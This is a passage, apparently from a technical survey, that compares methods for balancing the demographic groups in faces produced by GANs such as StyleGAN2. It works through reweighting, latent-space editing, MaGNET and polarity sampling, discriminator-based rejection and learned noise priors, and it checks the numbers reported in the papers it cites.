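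In a controlled test, however, the method had no measurable effect on DEO for high cheekbones, even at the highest imbalance, where it was most needed. The test used versions of CelebA in which one gender had 50%, 70% or 90% of the faces with high cheekbones, and a new GAN was trained on each. Adding pairs changed DEO from 7.0 to 6.6, from 19.6 to 19.4 and from 31.3 to 32.9, respectively, all within the margin of error.

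One likely reason is that the edits work worst for rare combinations. Only 2.3% of the training photographs show men with arched eyebrows. In edits meant to produce such faces, the ordinary classifier's eyebrow score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by 0.41 on average, although it should have stayed the same. For women without arched eyebrows, a common combination, it changed by 0.09. The classifier may itself be wrong about rare faces, but either way some of the added labels are doubtful.

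The method needs very few gender labels. Using 10 labelled photographs instead of all 162,770 raised DEO only from 9.6 to 11.1 across four attributes, which is within the margin of error.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also report better results than Fairness GAN, but the published comparison contains a mistake. It lists their classifier's overall error rate for men as 18%, which cannot be right because the rates for unattractive men (39%) and attractive men (27%) are both higher.

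### Training a classifier on a reweighted GAN's output

Choi and colleagues tested whether their reweighted generator also helps a classifier. They trained two GANs that take the label "attractive" as an input, one with importance weights and one without. They then added 135,000 generated faces to a biased set of 165,000 and trained a classifier on the mixture.

| Training data | Accuracy | Demographic parity distance |
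|---|---|---|
| Biased set alone | 79% | 0.038 |
| With faces from the unweighted GAN | 79% | 0.032 |
| With faces from the reweighted GAN | 75% | 0.002 |

The distance falls almost to zero, and accuracy falls by 4 points. However, Choi and colleagues define the distance as the difference in demographic parity between two classifiers and do not specify the second. It is probably not the ordinary parity gap, which was about 50 points for Sattigeri and colleagues' uncorrected classifier on the same label. The table may rank the three classifiers correctly, but it does not show how large a gap remains between men and women.

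The generator's weights also correct the shares of men and women but not the link between gender and the label. If 65% of women and 25% of men are labeled attractive in a balanced reference set, a perfect copy of that set has the same 40-point difference. The reference set was as large as the biased one, and the experiment included no classifier trained directly on the reference set.

### Is synthetic data better than reweighting?

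Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* that, with unlimited data, adding perfect synthetic examples gives the classifier the same objective as reweighting the real ones, so in theory it has no advantage. Suppose the four combinations of group and label have 2,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 3,000 examples. One can add 1,000 synthetic examples to the first and 2,000 to the third, or give their real examples weights of 1.5 and 3. Either way, each combination has a quarter of the weight in the average loss.

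Synthetic data can therefore help only when real examples are scarce, by filling the gaps between them, or when the generator has learned from other data. The GAN of Ramaswamy and colleagues had no other data, since it learned from the same photographs as the classifier. They compared their pairs with reweighting and with adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess gender from the classifier's internal features and the classifier learns to prevent it. These are averages over the 20 consistently or differently labelled attributes, with the first row calculated from the results by type:

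| Training | AP | DEO | BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3 | 19.4 | 0.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.6 | 5.7 | −2.8 |
| Adversarial | 81.3 | 23.9 | 1.5 |
| Image pairs | 81.5 | 16.7 | 0.5 |

Pairs clearly beat adversarial training, which made the opportunity gap worse. But reweighting removed about 70% of that gap, while pairs removed only 14%. Ramaswamy and colleagues object that reweighting loses precision and that its negative BA indicates a bias in the opposite direction. Reweighting does lose precision, but the test photographs have the same link between gender and label, so a classifier gains some AP by using gender. A negative BA can also mean that the predictions are less gendered than the labels, and the small DEO is consistent with this. If the main aim is equal opportunity, reweighting was the better method here, and it doesn't need a GAN.

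In simulations by Ma and colleagues, synthetic data worked slightly better than reweighting. The simulations used the four group sizes above, simple numerical features and 200 runs. The opportunity gap was 28.0 points without correction, 23.6 with reweighting, and 21.4 and 20.6 with two methods that create new examples by interpolating between real ones. These two methods were also about 2 points more accurate than reweighting on a balanced test set. The weight given to each combination mattered more than the choice between reweighting and synthetic data. When an algorithm searched for the best weights instead of making all four equal, reweighting reduced the gap to 16.7 points, well below either synthetic method with equal weights. With the same search, the synthetic methods reduced it to 14.5 and 15.3.

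On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, interpolated examples again gave a smaller gap between men and women than reweighting did. A diffusion model gave results similar to interpolation, so the more elaborate generator brought little benefit. None of these experiments used GANs or images, where generation errors are likely to matter more.

On one dataset, *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025) found that reweighting improved fairness by 11.5% on real data, while the best result on synthetic data was a 17.7% improvement. But the synthetic data had also gone through a fairness algorithm, so this supports combining synthetic data with fairness algorithms more than using it in their place. Some of those combinations made fairness worse.

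Both approaches can also narrow a gap by harming the group that was doing better. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied the standard weights that make label and group independent:

$$w(a,y)=\frac{\Pr(a)\Pr(y)}{\Pr(a,y)}$$

Suppose a disease affects 13.5% of a minority that makes up a fifth of the population, and 10% of everyone else. The minority's positive cases get a weight of 0.79, so the classifier learns less from them. In the simulations of this case, the classifier missed a larger share of the minority's cases, by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more per 10,000 minority members. This increase accounted for roughly three quarters of the apparent gain in fairness, while overall accuracy hardly changed. A generator that perfectly produced labels independent of group would give the classifier the same objective and so carry the same risk.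 An evaluation of either approach should therefore report each group's miss rate before and after the correction, because the gap between groups can shrink while the classifier misses more of the minority's cases.

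## Shifting the latent distribution along attribute directions

Rejection sampling balances a trained GAN's output exactly, but it discards most of its draws when a group is rare. Tan and colleagues avoid much of this waste by moving random latent codes from any group into the region of the group they want. They then fit a new distribution to each group's moved codes and draw equally from these distributions.

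### From random codes to balanced groups

The editing step comes from *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which assumes that a flat boundary, or hyperplane, divides the latent space for each binary attribute, such as glasses or no glasses. The unit vector $n$ is perpendicular to this boundary, and $n^\top w$ is the signed distance of a code $w$ from it.

Tan and colleagues use the intermediate codes $w$ of the StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. To find a boundary, they generate 50,000 images and score them with an attribute classifier. They then train a linear classifier to separate the codes of the 2% highest-scoring images from those of the 2% lowest-scoring. Its boundary gives $n$, and the edit is

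$$w' = w-(n^\top w)\,n+\alpha\,n$$

The first two terms put the code on the boundary, and the third moves it a fixed distance away. Tan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3 for one group and −3 for the other.

As a two-dimensional example, let $n=(0.6,\,0.8)$ point towards older faces and start from $w=(2,\,-1)$. The distance is $1.2-0.8=0.4$, slightly on the older side. The edits are

$$w'_{\text{old}}=(2,-1)+(3-0.4)(0.6,0.8)=(3.56,\;1.08)$$

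$$w'_{\text{young}}=(2,-1)+(-3-0.4)(0.6,0.8)=(-0.04,\;-3.72)$$

All three codes have the same position, −2.2, along the direction $(-0.8,\,0.6)$, which is parallel to the boundary. If age depends only on the distance from the boundary, and nothing else depends on that distance, the two new faces differ only in age.

For several attributes, the method makes one such move for each:

$$w' = w-\sum_i\big[(n_i^\top w)\,n_i-\alpha_i n_i\big]$$

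The signs of the $\alpha_i$ select a group, such as young people with glasses. Tan and colleagues make 2,500 edited codes per group, generate the images, and discard every code whose image the attribute classifier puts in the wrong group. They fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of ten Gaussians, to the remaining codes. If $q_a$ is the mixture for group $a$ and there are $K$ groups, the new latent distribution is

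$$q(w)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_a q_a(w),\qquad q_a(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\pi_{ak}\,\mathcal N(w;\mu_{ak},\Sigma_{ak})$$

Replacing $1/K$ with other weights would give other target shares. After this preparation, generating a new face requires only drawing from a mixture and running the generator, with no classifier.

### Results on StyleGAN2

Tan and colleagues generated 10,000 images for each test. The table gives the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. The last column converts the corrected value into a typical (root-mean-square) gap between a group's share and an equal share.

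| Attributes | Unmodified | StyleFlow | Corrected | Typical gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.246 | 0.101 | 0.000565 | 1.7 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.2 |
| Smiling | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| Black | 0.603 | – | 0.000345 | 1.3 |
| Asian | 0.319 | – | 0.000005 | 0.2 |
| White | 0.057 | – | 0.00000002 | 0.0 |
| Age, gender | 0.1205 | 0.1811 | 0.0201 | 5.0 |
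| Age, eyeglasses | 0.4079 | 0.1755 | 0.0079 | 3.1 |
| Gender, eyeglasses | 0.2808 | 0.0980 | 0.0013 | 1.3 |
| Black, gender | 0.6075 | – | 0.0102 | 3.6 |
| Asian, gender | 0.3305 | – | 0.0007 | 0.9 |
| Black, age | 0.6622 | – | 0.0033 | 2.0 |
| Asian, age | 0.3919 | – | 0.0018 | 1.5 |
| Age, eyeglasses, gender | 0.4771 | 0.3294 | 0.0170 | 2.3 |
| Black, age, gender | 0.7260 | – | 0.0159 | 2.2 |
| Asian, age, gender | 0.4575 | – | 0.0077 | 1.6 |

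These are large improvements. Black men and Black women together made up under 2% of the unmodified output, and after correction each of the four groups defined by "Black" and gender makes up roughly a quarter. With three attributes, an equal share is only 12.5%, so a gap of 2.3 percentage points is still almost a fifth of that share.

StyleFlow trains a reversible network to turn Gaussian noise into latent codes with requested attributes. It is a weak baseline for balancing, which it was not designed for. The released version cannot set race, and it made the balance worse for gender and for the combination of age and gender.

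Some of the single-attribute results are closer to an even split than fair coin flips would usually produce, because the method draws the same number of codes from each mixture. The split becomes uneven only when the classifier labels faces differently from the mixture they came from, and errors in opposite directions cancel. An imbalance of zero for smiling therefore doesn't mean that every face has the intended expression. For eyeglasses, the imbalance of 168 images means that at least 3.4% of the faces from one mixture received the wrong label.

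Tan and colleagues also removed parts of the method:

| Version | Age, eyeglasses | Gender, eyeglasses | Black, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0079 | 0.0013 | 0.0102 |
| No editing | 0.0497 | 0.0139 | 0.0292 |
| No classifier filter | 0.0200 | 0.0053 | 0.0404 |
| No mixture | 0.0122 | 0.0031 | 0.0267 |

Editing helps most where glasses are involved, which the paper attributes to the more varied codes that editing supplies for rare groups. The paper concludes that every part matters, but the last row of the table needs careful interpretation. It uses the edited codes directly, evidently without the filter, since codes the classifier had already approved would score almost exactly zero. This row does better than the one above it in all three tests, so fitting a mixture makes the balance worse, although the filter more than makes up for it. Keeping the approved codes themselves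 would give the best balance, but a mixture supplies unlimited new codes without further classification.

### Image quality and variety

Tan and colleagues describe the images as good and varied but show only samples and report no FID. Karakas and colleagues left the method out of their FID test because it does not change the generator. There is thus no measurement of how much the shift reduces image quality or variety.

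The edit should reduce variety, because it puts every code in a group at the same distance from the boundary. For age, this should produce clearly young and clearly old faces, with few middle-aged ones. A smaller $\alpha$ would keep more faces near the boundary, but Tan and colleagues found that $\alpha$ must be large enough for the edited faces to have the right attributes. Too large a value is also risky. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, moving codes far from the boundary changed the face so severely that it no longer looked like the same person.

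The mixture is also an approximation, because at most 2,500 codes are split among ten Gaussians, leaving about 250 to fit each one. An unrestricted covariance matrix in 512 dimensions has 131,328 independent values, so the fit has to use simpler matrices or regularisation. Either can lose relationships between dimensions that keep a face realistic.

### One classifier in three roles

The same attribute classifier selects the images that define the boundary, filters the edited codes and counts the groups in the result, so its mistakes can go unnoticed, as in model rebalancing. For example, if it labels 50% of the faces as Black but 15% of those do not look Black to people, the true share is 42.5%, assuming it misses no Black faces.

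Karakas and colleagues scored the released mixtures with their own classifiers, which provides a partial check. KL was 0.0330 for age and glasses (about four times the original figure), 0.0373 for age and gender, and 0.0019 for gender and glasses. These values are still 87% to 99% lower than those they measured for the unmodified generator. However, both teams' classifiers were trained on celebrity photographs, so they may share some mistakes.

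Tan and colleagues also used their balanced faces to test two commercial gender classifiers, and the results provide a better check of the gender balance. They treated the intended gender as correct. Microsoft Azure's labels differed from it for 0.7% of the men and 2.5% of the women, and Face++'s for 0.8% and 4.2%. If the services' labels are treated as correct instead, a sample intended to be half men would contain 50.9% men according to Azure and 51.7% according to Face++, so the gender balance holds, at least as these services classify gender.

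The results for race have no comparable check. *Debiasing Pretrained Generative Models by Uniformly Sampling Semantic Attributes* (Gerych, Hickey and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to race in another GAN, and KL divergence fell only from 0.68 to 0.60.

### Are the boundaries flat?

Shen and colleagues tested this assumption on 500,000 images from ProGAN. For each attribute, a flat boundary correctly classified over 95% of held-out images with extreme scores and over 75% of the remaining images. The 75% figure is weak evidence for an uncommon attribute, because if 16.5% of faces have glasses, always answering "no glasses" is right 83.5% of the time. Boundaries in StyleGAN's intermediate space were more accurate than those in its original latent space, which supports Tan and colleagues' choice to work there.

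The editing formula also assumes that the boundary passes through the origin. Any flat boundary through the origin splits standard Gaussian codes in half, so the assumption fails for an unbalanced attribute. A group with a 1.8% share would need a boundary 2.1 standard deviations from the origin. Codes placed at 3 would then be only 0.9 beyond the boundary, while codes at −3 would be 5.1 from it on the other side. StyleGAN2's intermediate codes are not Gaussian, so a boundary through their origin can divide them unevenly, but if that division is wrong, the formula has no offset to correct it.

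Rare groups also make the boundary harder to learn. At a 1.8% share, 50,000 images contain about 900 Black faces, but the top 2% is 1,000 images, so about 100 of the examples used to define "Black" are faces that the classifier labels as not Black.

Race adds a further difficulty because it has more than two categories. Gerych and colleagues object that the method assumes a single hyperplane can separate each group from the rest. This assumption would fail for a group in the middle of the latent space with others on several sides.

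### Perpendicular directions and rare combinations

The formula for several attributes works exactly only if their directions are perpendicular. In the two-dimensional example, let $n_g=(1,\,0)$ point towards glasses. Its overlap with the age direction is $n_g^\top n=0.6$, so older faces also tend to have glasses. Starting again from $(2,\,-1)$ and asking for distances of 3 for glasses and −3 for age, the formula gives

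$$w'=(2,-1)+(3-2)(1,0)+(-3-0.4)(0.6,0.8)=(0.96,\;-3.72)$$

The glasses distance is 0.96 instead of 3, because making the face younger also moved it away from glasses. If the starting face had an age distance above 2, the result would have no glasses. Asking for an old person with glasses instead makes the code overshoot both targets. Entanglement thus causes most failures in combinations that are already rare, and the filter then discards many of their codes.

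An exact solution exists. Let the columns of $N$ be the attribute directions and $\boldsymbol\alpha$ the list of wanted distances. The closest code that meets all of them is

$$w'=w+N(N^\top N)^{-1}(\boldsymbol\alpha-N^\top w)$$

This gives $(3,\,-6)$ for a young face with glasses and $(3,\,1.5)$ for an old face with glasses. The young face with glasses, which is the rare combination, is twice as far from the centre (6.7 against 3.4), and distortion is more likely at that distance.

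Tan and colleagues report that their directions are nearly perpendicular, so they use the simpler formula. Shen and colleagues also found almost perpendicular boundaries in StyleGAN's intermediate space, but making a face older there could still add glasses, so nearly perpendicular boundaries do not guarantee independent attributes. In ProGAN, adding glasses made faces look much older, but changing age hardly affected glasses. A single angle between two directions does not readily explain this asymmetry.

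The number of groups doubles with each two-valued attribute, so three attributes need eight mixtures and 20,000 edited images, and ten need 1,024 mixtures and 2.56 million images. But the number of boundaries grows only from three to ten, so editing avoids the search for examples of every combination.

### Keeping other traits in place

Tan and colleagues include their penalty for side effects on other attributes in a score with two parts:

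$$f=\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{fair}}(A_t)\,\|\,u\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{fair}}(A_c\mid A_t)\,\|\,P_G(A_c\mid A_t)\big)$$

$A_t$ are the target attributes and $A_c$ are the context attributes, which should keep their original proportions within each target group. $P_{\text{fair}}$ describes the corrected output and $P_G$ describes the original. The second term is the penalty, with $\beta=0.1$, and no step of the sampling procedure minimises it.

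Even an edit that changes only the target attribute can increase the penalty. Men made up 42% of the faces in Karakas and colleagues' sample from StyleGAN2 but 75% of those with glasses. If the edit adds glasses to random faces without affecting gender, only 42% of the people with glasses will be men. This may be desirable, but the context term penalizes it. With $\beta=0.1$, this would add only about 0.013 to the score, compared with 0.246 for the original shortage of glasses.

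The published results also seem to leave out the context term, although the paper describes the score as including it. Chance variation in even one context attribute would add about 0.00001 to the score, but the scores for smiling and white faces are 0 and 0.00000002. The tables therefore do not show whether the method preserves other traits.

Some side effects come from the training data and would occur even with perfect sampling. *Generative Visual Prompt* (2022) balanced race in a StyleGAN2 trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces from artworks, and obtained more sculptures, probably because almost all the paintings and sketches in MetFaces show white people. Rejection would have the same effect, since keeping more faces of other races also keeps more sculptures.

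### Learning the regions from labelled photographs

Later work models demographic regions without using a flat boundary. In *Toward responsible face datasets*, Rahimi, Ecabert and Marcel (2023) start with real photographs from MORPH, a dataset with demographic labels, and use an encoder to find a StyleGAN3 latent code that approximately reproduces each photograph. The groups therefore come from the dataset's labels instead of a classifier's labels for generated faces, which removes the circularity in Tan and colleagues' method.

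Rahimi and colleagues found these codes too entangled to model with a Gaussian mixture. They use a larger space that gives each layer of the generator its own code. They also model natural codes, whereas Tan and colleagues first move theirs to fixed distances on either side of a boundary. To separate the groups, Rahimi and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each code and then reconstructs it. An additional loss pulls compressed codes from the same group together and pushes different groups apart. They then fit a mixture of 1,000 Gaussians to each group's compressed codes, sample from it, and decode each sample into a latent code for StyleGAN3.

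A separate classifier, trained on FairFace, generally assigned the images to the intended group. The test used 1,000 images each of men, women, and white, Black and Latino people. It included no Asian people because the method needs enough labelled photographs of each group, and MORPH had too few of Asian people. Judging by face-recognition scores, the generated people were distinct from those in MORPH but resembled one another more than real people do.

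*Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2* searches outwards from a single example, which requires no photographs or boundary. This search supplied the synthetic data for model rebalancing. It took 17 minutes to produce 1,000 Black faces and 31 minutes to produce 1,000 Indian faces. These times are 49 and 24 times faster than those reported for rejection, although the paper claims "over 200 times". The rejection times are also puzzling. A random sample of 10,000 images contained 171 African faces and only 26 Indian ones, so rejection should have taken over six times as long for Indian faces, but it took slightly less time.

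The search also trades image quality against variety. Searching the intermediate latent space gave more variety than searching the original one, but the images were sometimes worse. After more than 500 steps from one starting point in the intermediate space, the faces began to look alike, so the search has to restart from new examples. *Balanced Face Dataset* (2023), which guides StyleGAN towards chosen skin colours, proposes saving time by sampling within a small radius of a suitable code. That would make variety depend even more on the number of starting points.

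## Sampling evenly over everything the generator can produce

*MaGNET* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) resamples the latent codes of a trained generator without group labels or any other way to tell which codes belong to which group. An image is rare when few latent codes produce images like it. Around those codes, a small step in latent space changes the image a lot. MaGNET measures this change using the generator alone and samples codes more often where the change is larger, so that the output evenly covers everything the generator can produce.

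### How stretching determines density

Suppose the latent code is a single number $z$ and the image $G(z)$ is a point on a line. The generator maps the codes between $z$ and $z+dz$ to a segment of length $|G'(z)|\,dz$. If the codes have density $q(z)$, this segment has probability $q(z)\,dz$, so the output has density $q(z)/|G'(z)|$ there.

A real generator has many latent dimensions and many more pixels. Its Jacobian $J(z)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent dimension. A small cube of codes around $z$ becomes a slanted box whose edges point along the columns of $J$, and its volume grows by the factor

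$$v(z)=\sqrt{\det\big(J(z)^\top J(z)\big)}$$

For example, if there are two latent dimensions and the columns of $J$ are perpendicular with lengths 2 and 3, then $J^\top J$ has 4 and 9 on its diagonal, and $v=\sqrt{36}=6$. If no two codes give the same image, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the output:

$$p_{\text{out}}(G(z))=\frac{q(z)}{v(z)}$$

This is constant when $q(z)$ is proportional to $v(z)$, which is MaGNET's weight. The possible outputs form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images, and the share of group $a$ becomes the fraction of that surface it occupies:

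$$p_a=\frac{\int v(z)\,\mathbf 1[h(G(z))=a]\,dz}{\int v(z)\,dz}=\frac{\text{volume of group } a}{\text{total volume}}$$

The group's share of the training data does not appear in this formula, so it affects the result only through what the generator learned to produce.

In practice, Humayun and colleagues draw many codes uniformly from a bounded region, compute $v$ for each, then draw from this pool with probability proportional to $v$. They tested the method on a variational autoencoder, another kind of generator, trained on pictures of the digit 8, most of which were cyan. The resampled digits had roughly uniform hues, except near red, where the training data were too sparse for the model to learn that part of the surface.

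### Equal coverage is not equal representation

Hues are a favourable case because every colour of the digit takes up about the same amount of space, whereas groups of people may take up different amounts. Suppose the latent codes are uniform on 0 to 1, and the generator maps the lower 90% evenly onto an interval of length 1 that contains the women, and the upper 10% evenly onto another interval of length 1 that contains the men. The stretching factors are $1/0.9\approx1.11$ and $1/0.1=10$. Weighting each code by its stretching factor gives the women a total weight of $0.9\times1.11\approx1$ and the men $0.1\times10=1$, an even split.

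Now suppose the men's interval has a length of 0.5, perhaps because the generator learned less variety from fewer photographs. Their stretching factor falls to 5 and their total weight to 0.5, so the split is about 67/33, even though the sampling is still even over the possible outputs. Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that attributes get equal representation only if they occupy equal volumes.

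Small differences in variation compound over many dimensions. If one group's images vary 5% less than another's in each of 30 directions, its volume is only $0.95^{30}\approx21\%$ as large, and its share of the samples is 18%. The method can also overshoot if the smaller group is more varied. On simple pictures of shapes, Gerych and colleagues found that MaGNET turned the majority into a minority.

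Volume also depends on how one measures distance between images. In pixel space, a busy background can count for more than any feature of the face. With StyleGAN2, one can instead apply MaGNET only to the network that turns $z$ into the intermediate code $w$, and sample evenly over the space of these codes. Humayun and colleagues call this style space, and they expected sampling there to improve fairness because they argue that attributes occupy similar volumes in it. Sampling in style space made gender and age more even, while sampling in pixel space mainly gave more varied accessories and physical features.

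### Polarity sampling

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk generalised the method in *Polarity Sampling* (2022) by raising the weight to a power $\rho$, the polarity:

$$q_\rho(z)\propto v(z)^\rho,\qquad p_{\text{out}}(G(z))\propto v(z)^{\rho-1}$$

Setting $\rho=1$ gives MaGNET's even coverage. Larger values favour rare outputs, and negative values favour common ones, as truncation does. At $\rho=0$ the latent codes are uniformly distributed, but the images are not. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) calls this setting "uniform sampling". For a GAN with a Gaussian prior, $\rho=0$ restores the original output only if one also draws the pool of codes from that prior.

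In the example above, polarity changes the share of men as follows:

| $\rho$ | Men's interval of length 1 | Men's interval of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 19% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 90% | 69% |

With the shorter interval, an even split needs $\rho\approx1.46$. Finding that value requires counting men and women in the output, which requires the classifier that the method was meant to avoid. A single parameter also cannot generally balance three or more groups.

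### Gender balance in StyleGAN2

Humayun and colleagues report that style-space MaGNET changed StyleGAN2's output from 67% women and 33% men to 60% and 40%. Their abstract calls this a 41.2% decrease in gender bias, because the distance from an even split fell from 17 percentage points to 10. The fairness discrepancy falls by the same percentage, from 0.240 to 0.141, while KL divergence falls by 66%. If the sampling was exactly uniform, women occupy about 60% of the volume in style space.

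The 67/33 gender split that MaGNET started from is unusually unbalanced. Other teams, using classifiers, found that the smaller gender made up 42% to 47% of the output of StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. Truncation is a likely reason for the difference, because it enlarges the majority. Humayun and colleagues used a truncation level of 0.5 for their qualitative experiments, including the displayed faces with gender labels. If the 67/33 split comes from truncated samples, turning truncation off might have improved the balance at least as much as MaGNET did.

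### Precision, recall and FID

The body of the MaGNET paper reports a recall of 0.822 and a precision of 0.92 for style-space sampling, relative increases of 4.1% and 3.0%. The abstract reverses the percentages, giving 4.1% for precision and 3.0% for recall. The increases are measured against several other ways of drawing latent codes, including Gaussians of different widths and a uniform distribution, so they do not isolate the gain over ordinary sampling.

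Sampling in pixel space improved StyleGAN2's FID from 2.74 to 2.66, but only when 4.1% of the sample came from MaGNET and the rest from ordinary sampling. Polarity sampling, with volume measured in the feature space of the Inception network, reached 2.57 at $\rho=0.01$. In the one-dimensional example, this polarity would raise the men's share only from 10% to 10.2%. The settings with the best FID are therefore far from even coverage, which is expected because FID compares the output with unbalanced training data.

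Lee, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs*, tested stronger settings on StyleGAN2, using 250,000 codes and Jacobians supplied by the method's developers. The supplement to *Polarity Sampling* has a similar test on ProGAN, trained on CelebA-HQ:

| Generator | Sampling | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, FFHQ | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.56 | 4.17 |
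| StyleGAN2, FFHQ | $\rho=1$ | 0.39 | 0.70 | 33.28 |
| StyleGAN2, FFHQ | $\rho=5$ | 0.38 | 0.71 | 34.11 |
| ProGAN, CelebA-HQ | Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.34 | 7.37 |
| ProGAN, CelebA-HQ | $\rho=1$ | 0.58 | 0.48 | 17.96 |

Sampling evenly gives more variety, but 61% of the StyleGAN2 faces fall outside the range of real photographs. Lee and colleagues note that the measure underestimates the range of real images in sparse regions, so some of these faces may be good pictures of unusual people, but many are probably defective. With ProGAN, Humayun and colleagues saw more images that were not celebrity faces at all.

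Weighting by $v$ makes such failures more likely. If real images form separate clusters, a continuous generator has to cross the gaps between them, and training pushes it to do so with as few codes as possible. This makes $v$ large in the gaps, where the images are unrealistic. Suppose that 90% of codes cover one realistic interval of length 1, 9% cover another of the same length, and the remaining 1% cross a gap of length 1. Sampling evenly then puts a third of the output in the gap. Humayun and colleagues therefore advise against the method when the true surface has gaps that the output must avoid.

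Rejection by group label avoids this problem because it keeps the original mix of images within each group. MaGNET changes the mix in every group because it samples that group's rare images more often, whether they show an uncommon kind of face or a rendering error.

### The cost of the Jacobians

Computing one Jacobian for StyleGAN2 on a Titan RTX graphics card took 5.03 seconds in pixel space and 1.12 seconds in style space. Humayun and colleagues found that 250,000 codes gave an adequate approximation. Computing the Jacobians for that many codes takes about two weeks in pixel space or just over three days in style space. Training StyleGAN2 takes about 35 days, so the method saves time, but less than a reader might expect from the phrase "without retraining". Rejection sampling, at its reported speed, would produce about 28,000 images of under-represented groups in two weeks.

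Even these times rely on approximations. The implementation first randomly projects each image onto 256 dimensions, then multiplies only the 30 largest singular values of the Jacobian (40 in style space), although $v$ is the product of all of them. Humayun and colleagues argue that the small singular values can be left out because they hardly vary between latent codes.

Drawing from the pool is quick, but its codes are fixed, and those with large weights recur. The papers also give an online version that tests fresh codes. As printed, it accepts a code with probability $v^\rho/(v^\rho+\sum_i v_i^\rho)$, where the sum runs over the whole pool. With 250,000 codes in the pool, about one fresh code in 250,000 would pass, so a single pixel-space image would take another two weeks. Dividing by the largest weight in the pool instead would give ordinary rejection sampling and be much faster.

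### Correcting finished images towards the training data

Other methods also resample a trained generator's output but aim to match the training data. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, train a classifier to distinguish real images from generated ones and, like Choi and colleagues, turn its odds into importance weights. Here the weights apply to generated images:

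$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_G(x)}$$

To produce an image, the method generates a batch and picks one image from it with probability proportional to $w$.

Suppose a GAN trained on 90% women and 10% men produces 95% women and 5% men. If the GAN renders each group correctly, the weights are $0.90/0.95\approx0.95$ for women and $0.10/0.05=2$ for men. With a large enough batch, resampling restores the 90/10 split. Grover and colleagues use "bias" to mean a departure from the data distribution, so a GAN that copies a 90/10 training set has no bias to correct.

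*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) computes the same ratio as $D/(1-D)$ from the GAN's discriminator and uses it for rejection sampling. In the example, the largest ratio is 2, so the sampler keeps every man and 47% of the women, which again gives 90/10.

Discriminators and classifiers are imperfect in practice. In one sample of 20,000 images, 98.9% had an acceptance probability below 0.0001. Azadi and colleagues therefore shift the scores to accept more images, so even a perfect discriminator would no longer recover the training distribution exactly. Sampling with the shifted scores lowered FID on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 14.79 to 13.57. Grover and colleagues' weights lowered FID from 20.40 to 17.29 for a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, but the FID between two sets of real images was 5.20, so most of the mismatch remained.

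A biased discriminator could also make the group shares worse. If it gives lower realness scores to Black men's faces, as one study found for StyleGAN3, rejecting images based on those scores may remove more of these faces. None of these experiments measured demographic shares.

Many later methods use the discriminator in similar ways. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) lists several that move latent codes or run Markov chains, and notes that they require a lot of computation. They also do not always improve the images. For StyleGAN2 trained on pictures of churches, Humayun and colleagues cite an FID of 7.36 for importance resampling, compared with 6.29 for ordinary sampling and 6.02 for polarity sampling at $\rho=0.2$.

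These corrections shift the output towards the distribution of the real images used to train the classifier. If those images came from a balanced reference set instead of the GAN's training data, the same procedure would shift the output towards equal representation. With a small reference set, however, the classifier could become as overconfident as the one Kim and colleagues examined, and a few generated images that happened to resemble the reference photographs would then dominate the output.

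## Learning a noise distribution that yields equal groups

Several researchers have tried to avoid the waste of rejection sampling by training a small network $M$ that turns Gaussian noise $v$ into a suitable latent code $z=M(v)$, which is then fed to the unchanged generator. Teo et al. trace this idea, called prior modification, to Frankel and Vendrow (2020), who added a small network to a GAN to make its output fairer.

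In the earlier example, where a Gaussian code above 1.28 gives a man's face and 10% of faces are men's, one can write down a perfect $M$. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $x$. The map is

$$\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}1.8\,\Phi(v) & v<0\\ 0.9+0.2\,\big(\Phi(v)-0.5\big) & v\ge 0\end{cases}$$

Negative noise now produces images of women and positive noise produces images of men, so the split is even. For example, $v=-1$ becomes $z=-0.57$, which produces a woman, and $v=1$ becomes $z=1.86$, which produces a man. Each half of the noise covers one group's region in proportion to the original density, so the mix within each group is the same as under rejection, but no draws are discarded. In a real latent space with hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows the shapes of the regions, so the network has to learn them.

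### Learning from a classifier's gradients

Wu, Motamed and colleagues train such a network, PromptGen, in *Generative Visual Prompt*. They first define the distribution of codes that it should produce. Of all distributions that give every group the same average probability according to a classifier, they want the one closest to the original prior in KL divergence. It has the form

$$q(z)\propto p(z)\,\exp\Big(\sum_a\beta_a\,\gamma_a(G(z))\Big)$$

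where $\gamma_a$ is the classifier's probability for group $a$. Gradient descent on a sample of generated images finds the numbers $\beta_a$. If the classifier is certain about every image, $q$ is exactly the distribution that rejection produces. For a 90/10 split, codes for men then get nine times the weight of codes for women. With the same $\beta$, a face that the classifier considers equally likely to be either would get three times the weight.

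PromptGen then learns to produce codes from $q$. It uses an invertible network, in which every output comes from exactly one input, because this makes the density of the output easy to calculate. Training minimises

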